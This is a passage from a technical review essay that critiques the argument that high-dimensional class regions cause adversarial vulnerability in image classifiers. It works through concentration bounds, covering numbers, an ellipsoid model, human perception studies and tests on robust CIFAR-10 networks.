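The choice of norm makes a large difference. Take the half of the cube where the first colour value is below 0.5. Expanding it by 0.5 in L2 covers the whole cube. If each value may change by at most 8/255, the expansion covers only about 53% of the cube, because changing the other 3,071 values doesn't help. The same per-value limit is enough, though, to move almost every image across the brightness plane. The shape of the set therefore matters much more under an L-infinity budget, and Shafahi and colleagues note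 that their guarantees for the cube are weak under that norm.

These percentages are shares of the whole cube, and nearly all images in the cube look like static. Photographs take up so little of the cube that all of them could fall in the exceptional share, so we can't conclude anything about them without a further assumption. Klartag (2012), in *Concentration of measures supported on the cube*, extends the result, with the weaker bound $e^{-r^2/9}$, to some uneven distributions, such as one whose density rises steadily from one side of the cube to the other, but photographs are distributed far more unevenly than that.

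### How far a tiny region must expand

The concentration function applies to sets that fill at least half of the space, but it also limits how far a much smaller set can be from most of the cube. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) prove this by contradiction in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, and their argument works in any concentrated space.

Let $A$ be a region with volume share $V$, and let $r$ be a distance at which $\alpha(r) < V$. Then the expansion $A_r$ covers more than half of the cube. Suppose instead that it covered at most half. The set $S$ of points outside $A_r$ would then have at least half of the volume, so by the definition of $\alpha$, expanding $S$ by $r$ would leave out a share of at most $\alpha(r)$. Since $A$ has a larger share than that, some point of $A$ would lie within $r$ of $S$. This is a contradiction, because every point of $S$ is farther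 than $r$ from $A$.

Since $\alpha(r)$ is at most $e^{-\pi r^2}$, it is enough that $e^{-\pi r^2} < V$. Solving for $r$ shows that the distance a region must expand to cover half of the cube is at most

$$r_{1/2} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V)}{\pi}}.$$

| Volume share $V$ | Expansion that is sure to cover half the cube | As a share of the distance between two random images (22.6) |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-1}$ | 0.9 | 4% |
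| $10^{-3}$ | 1.5 | 7% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 2.7 | 12% |
| $10^{-100}$ | 8.6 | 38% |
| $10^{-700}$ | 22.7 | 100% |

The distance grows very slowly as the region's share of the cube shrinks, because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. It would take about $10^{100}$ random images of static to hit a region with a share of $10^{-100}$ once, yet half of all images lie within a distance of 8.6 from that region. Once the expanded region covers half of the cube, the original bound applies to it, and expanding it by a further 1.2 is enough to cover 99%.

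A region can be tiny and still lie near most points, although "near" is relative to a distance of 22.6. The usual attack budget allows a distance of at most 1.74, and the formula guarantees one that short only for regions that fill more than about 1/13,000 of the cube. For a region that fills $10^{-100}$ of the cube, the guaranteed distance is five times as long. If a network's region is that small and attacks within the usual budget still reach it from most images, its volume can't explain why.

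When a region's share of the cube's volume falls to about $10^{-700}$, the guarantee becomes empty. About half of the cube lies within 22.6 of a single random image, which has no volume at all, and the formula gives no smaller distance for the region. A region can seem large and still have a share close to this. If every colour value has to lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the permitted images form a smaller cube with sides of 0.6, and its volume share is $0.6^{3072}$, or about $10^{-682}$. The formula guarantees only that half of the full cube lies within 22.3 of this region. A typical image of static is in fact only 4.0 away, because only the values below 0.2 or above 0.8 have to change, each by at most 0.2.

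Shafahi and colleagues similarly note that their version of the bound can apply to quite small sets, but only at distances comparable to the diagonal of the cube. The bound can therefore apply even when the distance is not small.

### Dimension, volume and nearness

We can't use volume to compare sets of different dimension. A curve has a length, a surface has an area, and both have zero volume in three-dimensional space. We also can't say whether a 2-metre thread is larger than a 3-square-metre sheet, because switching to centimetres multiplies the length by a hundred and the area by ten thousand.

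Comparing volumes across dimensions can be misleading, as unit balls show. A ball of radius 1 has a volume of 2 in one dimension (the length of a segment), 3.14 in two and 4.19 in three. The volume peaks at 5.26 in five dimensions, then falls to 0.026 in twenty and about $10^{-40}$ in a hundred. This doesn't mean that a hundred-dimensional ball has less room in it than a segment.

Covering numbers allow a fairer comparison. The covering number $N(S, r)$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $r$ that together contain the set $S$. It is a plain count, so it has no units, and one can compare it between sets of any dimension. Suppose $S$ is a $k$-dimensional ball of radius $R$. Each small ball covers at most a share $(r/R)^k$ of it, so

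$$N(S, r) \geq (R/r)^k.$$

Covering a set with small balls a tenth as wide takes at least 10 balls for a segment, $10^{20}$ for a ball in twenty dimensions and $10^{3000}$ for a ball in three thousand. By this count the higher-dimensional ball is far larger, even though its volume is numerically far smaller. The count also depends on the scale. A thread one millimetre thick is effectively a one-dimensional curve if the small balls are a centimetre wide, and a solid object if they are much narrower than the thread.

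Neither dimension nor volume alone determines how close a set comes to other points. The table below lists four sets in the CIFAR-10 cube. The last is a thread that passes through every image an ordinary image file can store, changing one colour value by one step at a time.

| Set | Strict dimension | Volume share | Distance from a typical image of static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.1 around mid-grey | 3,072 | about $10^{-6538}$ | 15.9 |
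| Images with every value at most 0.6 | 3,072 | about $10^{-682}$ | 8.1 |
| Images with every value from 0.2 to 0.8 | 3,072 | about $10^{-682}$ | 4.0 |
| Thread through every storable image | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |

The small ball has the highest possible participation ratio, 3,072, but is far from almost everything. The two smaller cubes have the same dimension, shape and volume and differ only in position, but one is twice as far from a typical image as the other.

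The thread is a curve with zero volume, yet every point of the cube is within 0.11 of it. Thickening it very slightly gives a tube with the full 3,072 dimensions and a volume as small as one likes. The tube's participation ratio is also close to 3,072, so this measure doesn't show whether a set is a tiny speck far from most of the cube or a tangle that passes close to every point.

The covering number can distinguish the speck from the thread if the balls are wide enough. One ball of radius 1 contains the entire speck. Suppose $N$ balls of radius 1 contain the thread. Every point of the cube is within 0.11 of the thread, so widening the balls to a radius of 1.11 makes them cover the whole cube. A ball of that radius has a volume of only about $10^{-3327}$, so $N$ must exceed $10^{3300}$. The same reasoning applies to any set that comes close to most of the cube. The set may have no volume,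 but its covering number must be enormous at a scale similar to that distance.

A set that lies within distance 1 of half of the cube needs more than $10^{2500}$ balls of radius 1 to cover it, and the easiest way to get a covering number that large is for the set to have high dimension. A flat 20-dimensional slice of the cube needs at most about $10^{35}$ such balls, whatever its orientation, so it can't come close to most images. A curve can, but only if it is extremely long and winding. High dimension makes nearness possible, but the set must also be wide in most of its directions and suitably placed. To infer distance from dimension, Salvatore and colleagues therefore need a model of the region's shape, and they use an ellipsoid.

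## The argument from high-dimensional class regions to vulnerability

Salvatore and colleagues explain adversarial examples with a chain of five claims:

1. An ordinary network's class regions have very high dimension, close to the 3,072 of the whole cube.
2. A region with that many dimensions fills a large part of the input space.
3. Every image therefore lies close to every class region.
4. A small perturbation is therefore enough to move an image out of its own class and into any other.
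5. To resist such perturbations, a network needs class regions of lower dimension.

The dimension estimates depend heavily on the starting noise. Even if they are right, the rest of the argument could still fail, because a set's dimension does not determine its volume or its distance from other points.

The confidences for one image add up to 1, so no image can have more than 90% confidence in two classes. The ten class regions therefore don't overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of the cube. Salvatore and colleagues did not measure the volume of any region, though a rough estimate would be easy. Their climbs start from random static, so the share of starting images that already pass the threshold is an estimate of the region's share of the cube. The argument doesn't require the regions to be large, because it is enough for each to come close to most images, and a set with almost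 no volume can do that.

### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between roughly 20 dimensions for photographs and 3,060 for class regions "exponential misalignment". Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they conclude that a network confidently assigns exponentially more inputs to "cat" than a person would. They use photographs of cats to represent the inputs a person would accept.

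Covering numbers measure this gap better than volumes do. If both sets were balls ten times as wide as the small balls covering them, the covers would need at least $10^{20}$ and $10^{3060}$ small balls, respectively. If they were only twice as wide, these lower bounds would be about a million and $10^{921}$.

In these counts, the exponent is the dimension and the base is the width of the set relative to the small balls. A set that fits inside one small ball needs only one, whatever its dimension, but a high-dimensional set that is slightly wider can need a huge number. A 3,060-dimensional ball that is 3% wider than the small balls needs at least $10^{39}$ of them, while a 20-dimensional ball that is ten times as wide needs fewer than $10^{27}$.

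The participation ratio (PR) doesn't depend on a region's size, so it can't show that the region is wide enough. The short climbs are better evidence, because if most of them are shorter than 1, covering the region takes more than $10^{2500}$ balls of radius 1. The network then accepts exponentially many distinguishable images as cats. This argument doesn't require estimating a dimension.

### The ellipsoid model

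To get from dimension to distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the class region with a filled ellipsoid, which is a ball stretched by different amounts along perpendicular axes. The ellipsoid has $d$ dimensions and sits in the $D$-dimensional input space, as a flat oval plate might hang in a room. Its semi-axes $r_1, \dots, r_d$ are the distances from its centre to its surface along each axis. The expected squared distance from a random image $x_0$ to the ellipsoid follows in four steps:

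1. Choose the centre $c$ at random in the cube, independently of $x_0$. Each value of $x_0$ and of $c$ has a variance of 1/12, so the difference $z = x_0 - c$ has a variance of 1/6 in every direction.
2. Split $z$ into a part along the $d$ directions in which the ellipsoid extends and a part along the other $D - d$. These parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared distances add up.
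3. In the $D - d$ directions the ellipsoid has no width and can't reach towards the image. Each direction contributes its full variance, which gives $(D-d)/6$ in total.
4. The part of $z$ along the other $d$ directions has a length close to $\sqrt{d/6}$ when $d$ is large. Treat the ellipsoid as a ball whose radius $R$ is the root mean square of the semi-axes. If $R$ is at least $\sqrt{d/6}$, the ball reaches far enough and adds no distance. Otherwise a gap of $\sqrt{d/6} - R$ remains.

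Together these give

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{dist}^2\right] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \left(\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right\}\right)^2.$$

If the ellipsoid is wide enough for the second term to vanish, the distance depends only on the dimension. At $d = 20$, the squared distance is $3{,}052/6 \approx 509$, almost the same as the 512 between two random images. At $d = 3{,}060$, the squared distance is only 2, so the distance is about 1.4, within the 1.74 that the usual attack budget allows. Salvatore and colleagues want to explain this effect.

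At $d = 3{,}072$ the first term is zero, and the result depends entirely on the radius.

| Dimension $d$ | Radius $R$ | Squared distance from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | at least 1.9 | 509 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 468 |
| 3,072 | 10 | 159 |
| 3,072 | 19.3 | 11 |
| 3,072 | at least 22.7 | 0 |

A full-dimensional ellipsoid with a radius of 1 is nearly as far from a random image as the 20-dimensional one.

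In their own example, Salvatore and colleagues draw the semi-axes at random between 6 and 30. If all lengths in that range are equally likely, $R$ is 19.3 and the formula gives a squared distance of 11 at full dimension. They report about 50. The discrepancy comes from treating the ellipsoid as a ball. The radius $R$ averages the squares of the semi-axes, so the long ones dominate it. But a point lies inside an ellipsoid only if

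$$\sum_i \frac{z_i^2}{r_i^2} \leq 1,$$

and the short semi-axes dominate this sum. For a typical random image it is about $512/180 \approx 2.8$, so the image is well outside. Solving for the nearest point of the ellipsoid, without the ball approximation, gives a squared distance of about 52. The reported figure is therefore right for these semi-axes, and the simplified formula makes the region look closer than it is.

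Points drawn evenly from this ellipsoid lie about 19 from its centre, while images drawn evenly from the cube lie only about 16 from mid-grey. So the ellipsoid is more spread out than the set of all possible images, and much of it lies outside the cube. The distance calculation still holds if the ellipsoid's axes line up with the pixel values, because each value of the nearest point then lies between the corresponding values of the centre and the random image, which makes the nearest point a valid image. But no ellipsoid that fits inside the cube could come close to most images. For example, the largest ball that fits has a radius of 0.5, and a typical image is 15.5 away from it.

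Even with these long axes, the ellipsoid contains almost none of the cube. The sum above varies by only about 0.1 between random images, so it almost never falls from 2.8 to 1. The model supports the claim that a region can be fairly close to everything, but it contradicts the claim that such a region fills much of the space.

The measured dimension doesn't determine the semi-axes, so they have to be assumed. Shrinking every semi-axis of the example ellipsoid to a thousandth of its length would leave its PR at about 2,100 but raise the squared distance from about 52 to 511. Gaussian width would suit the argument better because it depends on both size and dimension. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, give it as about $r\sqrt{d}$ for a ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions. A ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions has a width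 of about 55, about the same as a 20-dimensional ball of radius 12.

### How near is near enough for an attack?

A squared distance of 50 is about a tenth of the squared distance between two random images, but an attack limited to 8/255 per colour value can move an image by a squared distance of only about 3. The corresponding distances are 7.1 and 1.74. A move of 7.1 spread evenly over the image changes each colour value by about 32/255, four times the attack's limit.

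The model therefore accounts for regions that are near compared with other random images, but not for regions within reach of an attack. Using a ball of radius 20.9 instead of 1 would give a squared distance of 3, but the dimension estimates provide no basis for that choice.

An attack differs from the model in two other ways. It starts from a photograph, while the model starts from static, and photographs might lie in an unusual part of the cube. It also doesn't need 90% confidence in the wrong label, so it can succeed without reaching the class region, which strengthens Salvatore and colleagues' argument.

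The best reply to these objections is that Salvatore and colleagues also measured distances in networks, in addition to using the ellipsoid model. For the regions with the highest dimensions, the squared length of their climbs is close to zero, well below the 50 given by the model. To check that static is a fair substitute for photographs, they started climbs to the "truck" region from photographs of the other nine classes. In networks where the truck region was far from static, it was also far from photographs. A climb need not take the shortest route, so each measured distance is an upper limit on the true one.

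I would put much more weight on these measurements than on the model.

These measurements are direct and address the concern about photographs, but the distances run up to about 600, and on that scale a value near zero is hard to compare with an attack's distance of 3. The distance of about 600 for the regions with the lowest dimensions is also more than the model allows, since even a single random point is only 512 away. Salvatore and colleagues note that climbing tends to push colour values towards 0 and 1, which probably carries those images well past the nearest point of the region.

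But if the truck region lies very close to photographs of dogs, a small change can make the network classify one as a truck, whatever the dimension. Dimension is supposed to explain why the region is so close, and the ellipsoid explains this only after one has chosen its radii.

### Does robustness require low-dimensional regions?

The first four claims would not establish the fifth even if they were true of every ordinary network, because a high-dimensional region can be far from the photographs that matter. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) mention a trivial case in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. If 95% of images show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is right 95% of the time. Its region for "dog" is the entire input space, so no perturbation can change its answer.

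*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) provides a less trivial example. In the CIFAR-10 training set, even the closest pair of images from different classes differs by 0.212 in at least one colour value, while the usual attack can change each value by at most 0.031. If a classifier knows every image in each class, it can assign any input to the class with the nearest member, where distance is the largest difference in any one colour value. A cat image is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 0.212 from every other class. After a perturbation smaller than 0.106, it is less than 0.106 from the cats and more than 0.106 from the other classes, so its label stays the same.

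This classifier labels every point in the cube, including all the static. If it also reports full confidence in each answer, its ten class regions fill the cube, yet it withstands attacks more than three times as large as the usual ones. Nobody can build it exactly, because the proof assumes we know all possible cat images, not just a sample. Yang and colleagues therefore present it as evidence that accurate and robust classifiers exist, and say that current training methods fall short of them.

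Any classifier that gives every input one of ten labels must assign at least a tenth of the cube to some class. By the bound in the previous section, half of the cube then lies within 0.9 of that class, and 99% lies within 2.1. This is true however robust the classifier is on photographs, so a robust classifier can have a class region that lies close to most static. The argument guarantees this for at least one class, if the region includes every input given that label and not only those the classifier labels confidently.

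The size of a network's high-confidence regions also depends on the scale of its scores. The network computes its confidences from ten scores, and multiplying them all by a large constant pushes almost every image above 90% confidence in its top class. The order of the scores stays the same, so the labels and the set of successful perturbations do too. A robust network's regions can therefore grow without making it less robust. Dividing the scores shrinks an ordinary network's regions, possibly to nothing, but leaves it just as vulnerable.

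*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) reports that adversarial training generally lowers a network's confidence, and that replacing components such as the activation function also changes it. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 may therefore select more extreme images in a robust network than in an ordinary one, which could explain some of the difference in dimension between them.

Pal and colleagues prove a necessary condition for robustness, but it applies to the data. If a classifier is robust, at least one class must have a localized distribution, meaning that most of its images lie in a set whose volume is exponentially small in the input dimension. The proof uses the fact that a robustly classified image must lie at least the attack distance from the boundary of its class region. Trimming a layer of that thickness off a high-dimensional region removes nearly all of its volume,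 so the images must fit into the tiny core that remains, though the region around the core can be any size.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that localization isn't sufficient either, because two classes could be localized in the same place. Pal and colleagues show that a robust classifier exists if the sets holding the classes are also far enough apart.

Low dimension does not guarantee robustness, as a contrived example shows. Suppose a network's region for "truck" consists of tiny balls, one next to each test photograph of something else, within the attack budget. The balls are spread out in the same way as the photographs, so samples from the region would have a PR of around 10, yet an attacker could turn all of those photographs into a "truck". A region needs only about as many dimensions as the photographs have to come close to all of them, whereas it needs an enormous covering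 number to come close to most static. Training is unlikely to produce a region like the one in the example.

Low dimension could also be a by-product of robustness. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) studied the input gradient, which measures how strongly a network's output responds to each colour value. They proved that, for small random noise, a network is relatively insensitive to changes that lead away from the data exactly when its gradient points mostly along the data. In experiments, they found this insensitivity in networks trained with three robustness methods, including adversarial training.

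The climbs that produce samples of a class region follow these gradients. If robust training confines the gradients to fewer directions and lengthens the climbs, the samples will have a lower PR even if dimension plays no causal role. Salvatore and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of this account. Even in their most robust networks, the main directions of variation within class regions match those of photographs only slightly better than chance. But their climbs start from static, where gradients may behave differently than they do near photographs.

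Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional class regions, as measured with cutting planes, were more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. This is evidence against treating low dimension as a requirement for every kind of robustness. However, neither noise nor corruption of this kind is an adversarial attack, and the cutting-plane dimension also depends on size and distance.

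Salvatore and colleagues could reasonably answer that these counterexamples are artificial, and that their claim concerns networks people actually train. If so, the robust networks among those people train should have lower-dimensional regions that lie farther from random images. But that correlation wouldn't show whether these properties cause robustness or are a by-product, and none of the networks they studied was trained to lower the dimension. To test causation, one would have to train networks directly for lower-dimensional regions and see whether their robust accuracy rises. The closest existing evidence may be a result by Ganz and colleagues, cited by Srinivas and colleagues. Training networks to have gradients that look meaningful to people made them more robust, so the influence may run in both directions.

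## Whether human categories occupy fewer dimensions

The gap between about 20 dimensions and about 3,060 depends on what counts as the human category. Salvatore and colleagues compare photographs of cats with a network's whole class region, which includes inputs that no camera would produce. The comparable human category is every image a person would confidently call a cat, including drawings, cartoons, and photographs taken through a dirty window.

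Most of the gap in dimension between the human and network categories disappears if we restrict both to photographs. An ordinary network confidently classifies as cats most of the photographs that a person would, so the two sets should have about the same dimension. The network's measured dimension becomes large only when the search extends to images that aren't photographs, and nobody has run the same search on people.

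### A cat with noise is still a cat

If you change every colour value in a photograph of a cat by a tiny random amount, you still have a picture of a cat. The set of images that humans recognise as cats therefore extends at least a little way in all 3,072 directions, so its strict dimension is 3,072, the same as that of the network's set.

Human categories can have effective dimensions just as high as a network's. Suppose we make a million copies of one cat photograph, shifting each colour value in each copy at random by at most 1/255. All the copies still show a cat, but their participation ratio (PR) and two-nearest-neighbour estimate (2NN) are the same as for pure static, and nearly the same as for an ordinary network's "cat" region.

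That example is extreme because it uses only one photograph. In a varied collection, the differences between photographs outweigh faint noise. Suppose the photographs have a PR of 10, and let $q$ be the total variance of the noise divided by that of the photographs. The noise adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(1+q)^2}{\frac{1}{10} + \frac{2q + q^2}{D}}.$$

Colour values in CIFAR-10 photographs have a variance of about 0.06. Random shifts of up to 8/255 give a $q$ of about 0.005 and raise the PR only to 10.1. Even noise with as much variance as the photographs raises it to about 40. The 2NN estimate is more sensitive to noise because it uses only the closest pairs. If noise doubles the squared distance between neighbouring photographs, the ratio of the distances to the second-nearest and nearest neighbours moves about halfway towards 1, and the estimate roughly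 doubles.

Strong noise can raise the PR much further if it leaves the cat visible, for example by filling the space around it. The unreviewed blog post mentioned earlier suggests this and reports that both estimators reached about 250 for images that a person would still accept. This number is plausible but only a rough indication, because the post describes the method in a few sentences and reports no test with viewers. If we shrink the CIFAR-10 cats to 16 × 16 pixels, surround them with static, and assume that they keep their PR and their variance per value, the PR is 248.

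Larger images leave more room for static. Salvatore and colleagues measured the first value in the table below, and the others are calculated from it or from the formula for pure noise.

| Set of images | Input dimension | PR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of cats | 3,072 | 10 |
| The same photographs with shifts of up to 8/255 | 3,072 | 10.1 |
| Cats shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels and surrounded by static | 3,072 | 248 |
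| One photograph with shifts of up to 1/255 | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10 cats at full size in a 224 × 224 image of static | 150,528 | about 35,000 |
| The same, with the contrast of the cats halved | 150,528 | about 123,000 |

The last value is close to the 130,000 reported for an ordinary ImageNet network, although every image in that set contains a recognisable cat. A high PR therefore doesn't show that a set contains images people would reject.

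Images of static are also fairly close to the human set. Pasting a CIFAR-10 cat into the middle of a 224 × 224 image of static moves the image by about 21, while two such images of static are about 158 apart. Nearly all static is therefore within 22 of an image that shows a cat. By the covering argument used earlier, covering the human set would take more than $10^{49{,}000}$ balls of radius 22, which is more than it could take to cover any flat 20-dimensional set.

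### People reject the static itself

Salvatore and colleagues could concede all of this and still reply that the images an ordinary network classifies as cats look like static, and that a person would not call them cats. Two sets can have the same strict dimension and still contain very different images. I think this reply is right, but it replaces a claim about dimension with one about which images each set contains and how close the set comes to everything else.

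Salvatore and colleagues judged their samples by eye, whereas Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran controlled experiments on a closely related kind of image. Metamers are physically different inputs that a system treats as the same. To make one for a network, the researchers recorded the network's internal activity at some stage of processing a photograph, then adjusted white noise by gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activity. This is stricter than requiring 90% confidence, because the image's activity must match that of a particular photograph at that stage and at every later one.

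About 20 people in each experiment sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks tested, people recognised fewer images as the matching moved to later stages, and were near chance at the last stages. The networks still classified these images the same way as the original photographs. Many of the generated images looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern.

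Other networks usually failed to recognise these late-stage images too. Each network therefore recognises a large set of images that neither people nor other networks recognise, so part of the difference between a network and people is specific to that network. Individual people might also have their own sets. Feather and colleagues say they can't rule this out directly because nobody can compute gradients through a brain, but they doubt it because changes to training and architecture made the networks' sets less idiosyncratic.

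Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate a network's labels for many strange images, including some that look like television static. Guessing a network's label is different from seeing the object, so this finding need not contradict the claim that people reject static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between people and images. They attribute much of it to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance.

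Feather and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of error, which matters for the dimension argument. People still recognise an adversarial example near a cat photograph as a cat, but the network misclassifies it. The second kind of error occurs when the network classifies a metamer as a cat even though people can't recognise it. Fixing one kind need not fix the other. For example, the robust nearest-image classifier described earlier still gives a label to all static.

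Their results fit this distinction. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of the same network were also about equally robust, yet one had much more recognisable metamers than the other.

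### Small changes that move human judgements

The other half of the comparison concerns images that differ slightly from photographs. If the human category "dog" lies far from every photograph of a cat, people should still answer "cat" after any small change to the photograph. Several experiments have tested this, and the results depend on how the researchers changed the photographs and how long people looked at them.

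Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people images for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed each colour value by up to 32 steps out of 255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The researchers designed them to fool ten networks at once, after blurring the images roughly as the eye does. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which preserves its size and texture but breaks its match with the image.

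People made more errors with the correctly aligned perturbations than with the flipped ones. In a separate test where neither available answer was correct, people chose the attack's target class more often than chance would predict. When people had unlimited time, though, the perturbations generally did not change what they saw.

Longer viewing doesn't remove the influence completely. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same picture side by side, with no time limit. In one experiment, they pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards a different wrong class, such as "truck", then asked which looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed something else. About 390 people took part. When the perturbation changed each pixel value by at most two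 steps out of 255, people chose the version it favoured on 52% of trials, against 50% by chance. A network that had not been used to build the perturbations made the same choice on 85.3%.

This bias is reliable but very small, and people showed it when comparing images. When they had to name the object in a single altered image, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. The perturbation makes the picture look very slightly more cat-like to a person but leaves it far from the human category "cat".

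Perturbations made with robust networks have a much larger effect. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people images of 224 × 224 pixels for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. They allowed changes with an L2 length of up to 30, while typical ImageNet photographs lie about 130 apart. A change of 30 spread evenly across the image would shift each colour value by about 20 out of 255.

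| Change of length 30 | Effect on people's answers |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Answers stay stable |
| Built with an ordinary network | Very little effect |
| Built with an adversarially trained network to disrupt the answer | About 90% no longer name the original category |
| Built with an adversarially trained network to produce a chosen category | About 60% name the chosen category (chance is 11%) |
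| The same, starting from uniform static | About 70% name the chosen category |

Human categories therefore also lie closer to photographs of other things than we would expect from random noise. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to the disruption. The result for static agrees with the distance of 22 calculated above, although Gaziv and colleagues say that images made from static were often unconvincing for some categories. A person who must pick one of nine animals may answer "frog" because of a greenish blob, without being confident that it is one.

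These distances are still larger than those at which networks fail. Disrupting people took about twice as much change as disrupting a separately trained robust network equally often, and ordinary networks fail under changes that people barely notice. The experiment supports the view that people tolerate larger changes than ordinary networks do, but not the view that human categories are thin 20-dimensional sheets far from everything else.

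On CIFAR-10, some attacks within the usual budget of 8/255 also change what people see. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues showed people the attacked images that their best network misclassified, and people misclassified many of them too. The researchers call such images invalid because the attack has damaged or replaced the evidence for the original label. Perfect robust accuracy may therefore be the wrong target for this benchmark, and the boundary of the human category must lie within 8/255 of at least some photographs.

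### Measuring both sets in the same way

A fair comparison would apply the same sampling procedure to people and networks. The main difficulty is that we can't compute gradients for people. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by generating images during the experiment. It changes a reference photograph in a direction taken from a network's internal features, then adjusts the size of the next change according to the person's answer, to find the point where the person begins to notice a difference.

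Kamao and colleagues asked participants whether images looked identical, but say the method also works with other tasks, so researchers could instead ask whether an image still shows a cat. The method explores only tens of directions at a time, so it can measure how wide a human category is in each of those directions but can't estimate how many of the 3,072 directions the category extends in.

The simplest test of dimension would be to collect some images by following a network's gradients, as Salvatore and colleagues did, and others by altering photographs for as long as people still accept them. People and the network would then judge all the images. The first collection would show how much of the network's region people reject, and the second how much of the human set the network misses. Both searches would start from the same photographs and the same static, so that the choice of starting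 images could not create a gap in dimension.

People would also need a "none of these" option, because if they had to pick a category, their guesses would count as acceptance. The choice of thresholds also matters, since a network's confidence can be rescaled without changing its labels. One solution is to set the thresholds so that people and the network accept the same share of ordinary cat photographs.

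Ten people judging each of 1,000 images would give 10,000 judgements, a manageable number that would take about 100 sessions of the length Gaziv and colleagues used. With 1,000 accepted images, a set with a true PR of 3,072 would have a measured PR of about 750, which is easy to tell apart from 10. Recording how far each starting image of static had to move before people accepted it, and before the network did, would be even more informative, because that distance bears directly on adversarial examples.

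## Tests across networks of different robustness

If high-dimensional class regions make networks vulnerable, networks that resist attacks well should have regions of lower dimension, and those regions should lie farther from random images. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on networks that other researchers had already trained.

### Eighteen networks on CIFAR-10

The researchers tested 18 networks from RobustBench. One is the ordinary network, which has a robust accuracy of 0%. The other 17 have defences and include the top-ranked network, by Bartoldson and colleagues. For each network, the researchers started from static and raised its confidence in each class to 90%. They estimated the participation ratio (PR) and two-nearest-neighbour dimension (2NN) of the class regions, then averaged the results over the ten classes.

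Both estimates fall as robust accuracy rises. The PR drops from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones, and the 2NN drops from at least 500 to about 150. By the same methods, photographs of a single class have a PR of about 10 and a 2NN of about 24. The 2NN estimates for class regions would rise with more samples, but the networks rank in the same order at every sample size Salvatore and colleagues tried, so the trend probably isn't due to having too few samples.

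The averages hide large differences between classes. The table below shows the region for "dog" in four of the networks, along with some other regions.

| Robust accuracy | PR of the "dog" region | PR of other regions | Classes with recognisable samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | about 3,060 | none |
| 43.21% | 1,397 | up to 3,016 (frog) | none |
| 60.04% | 307 | 289 (horse) | dog, horse |
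| 71.07% | 133 | 140 (horse), 80 (deer) | dog, horse, deer |

The network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% fits the theory badly. All of its regions have a PR of at least 1,397, and its "frog" region has almost the same PR as an ordinary network's. The network withstands the leaderboard's attacks on 4,321 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 show frogs, so at least 3,321 of those 4,321 show something else, which is more than a third of all the test photographs without a frog. The attacks could not turn any of these into a "frog" within the budget. So even when a region's PR is close to the maximum, an attacker can't always move an image into it.

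Most of the gain in robustness also comes before most of the drop in dimension. Between the ordinary network and the one at 43%, the PR of the "dog" region roughly halves. Between 43% and 71%, it shrinks to less than a tenth of its value at 43%. The first 43 points evidently didn't require regions anywhere near as low-dimensional as the photographs, though further gains could still depend on lowering the dimension.

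The averages omit two regions, "dog" in a network by Cui and colleagues and "horse" in the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, because the climbs failed. Dog and horse regions have low PRs in the other robust networks, so leaving them out probably makes these two averages slightly too high, which if anything weakens the trend.

Salvatore and colleagues also left out networks with gradient masking, whose gradients give an attacker little useful information even though small harmful perturbations still exist. They did so because sampling these networks' regions would take much more computation, but a few of them would have made a good control. Climbs that follow uninformative gradients should wander or fail, so the regions might appear distant and low-dimensional even in a network that isn't robust. That result would mean the estimates partly measure how hard a region is to find.

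### Distance from static

The squared distances from static come from the same climbs. They fall from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions towards zero for the highest, and Salvatore and colleagues count this trend as a second confirmed prediction.

It is related to the PR, though. Short climbs leave the PR close to that of the starting static. After a long climb, the changes to the image outweigh the static, so the PR mostly reflects how those changes vary.

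To see how strong this effect can be, take the earlier example of climbs that move images only within the same ten directions, and suppose that networks differ only in how far the images have to go. Let $m$ be the average squared distance, and ignore the limits on colour values. The static contributes a variance of 1/12 in every direction, so

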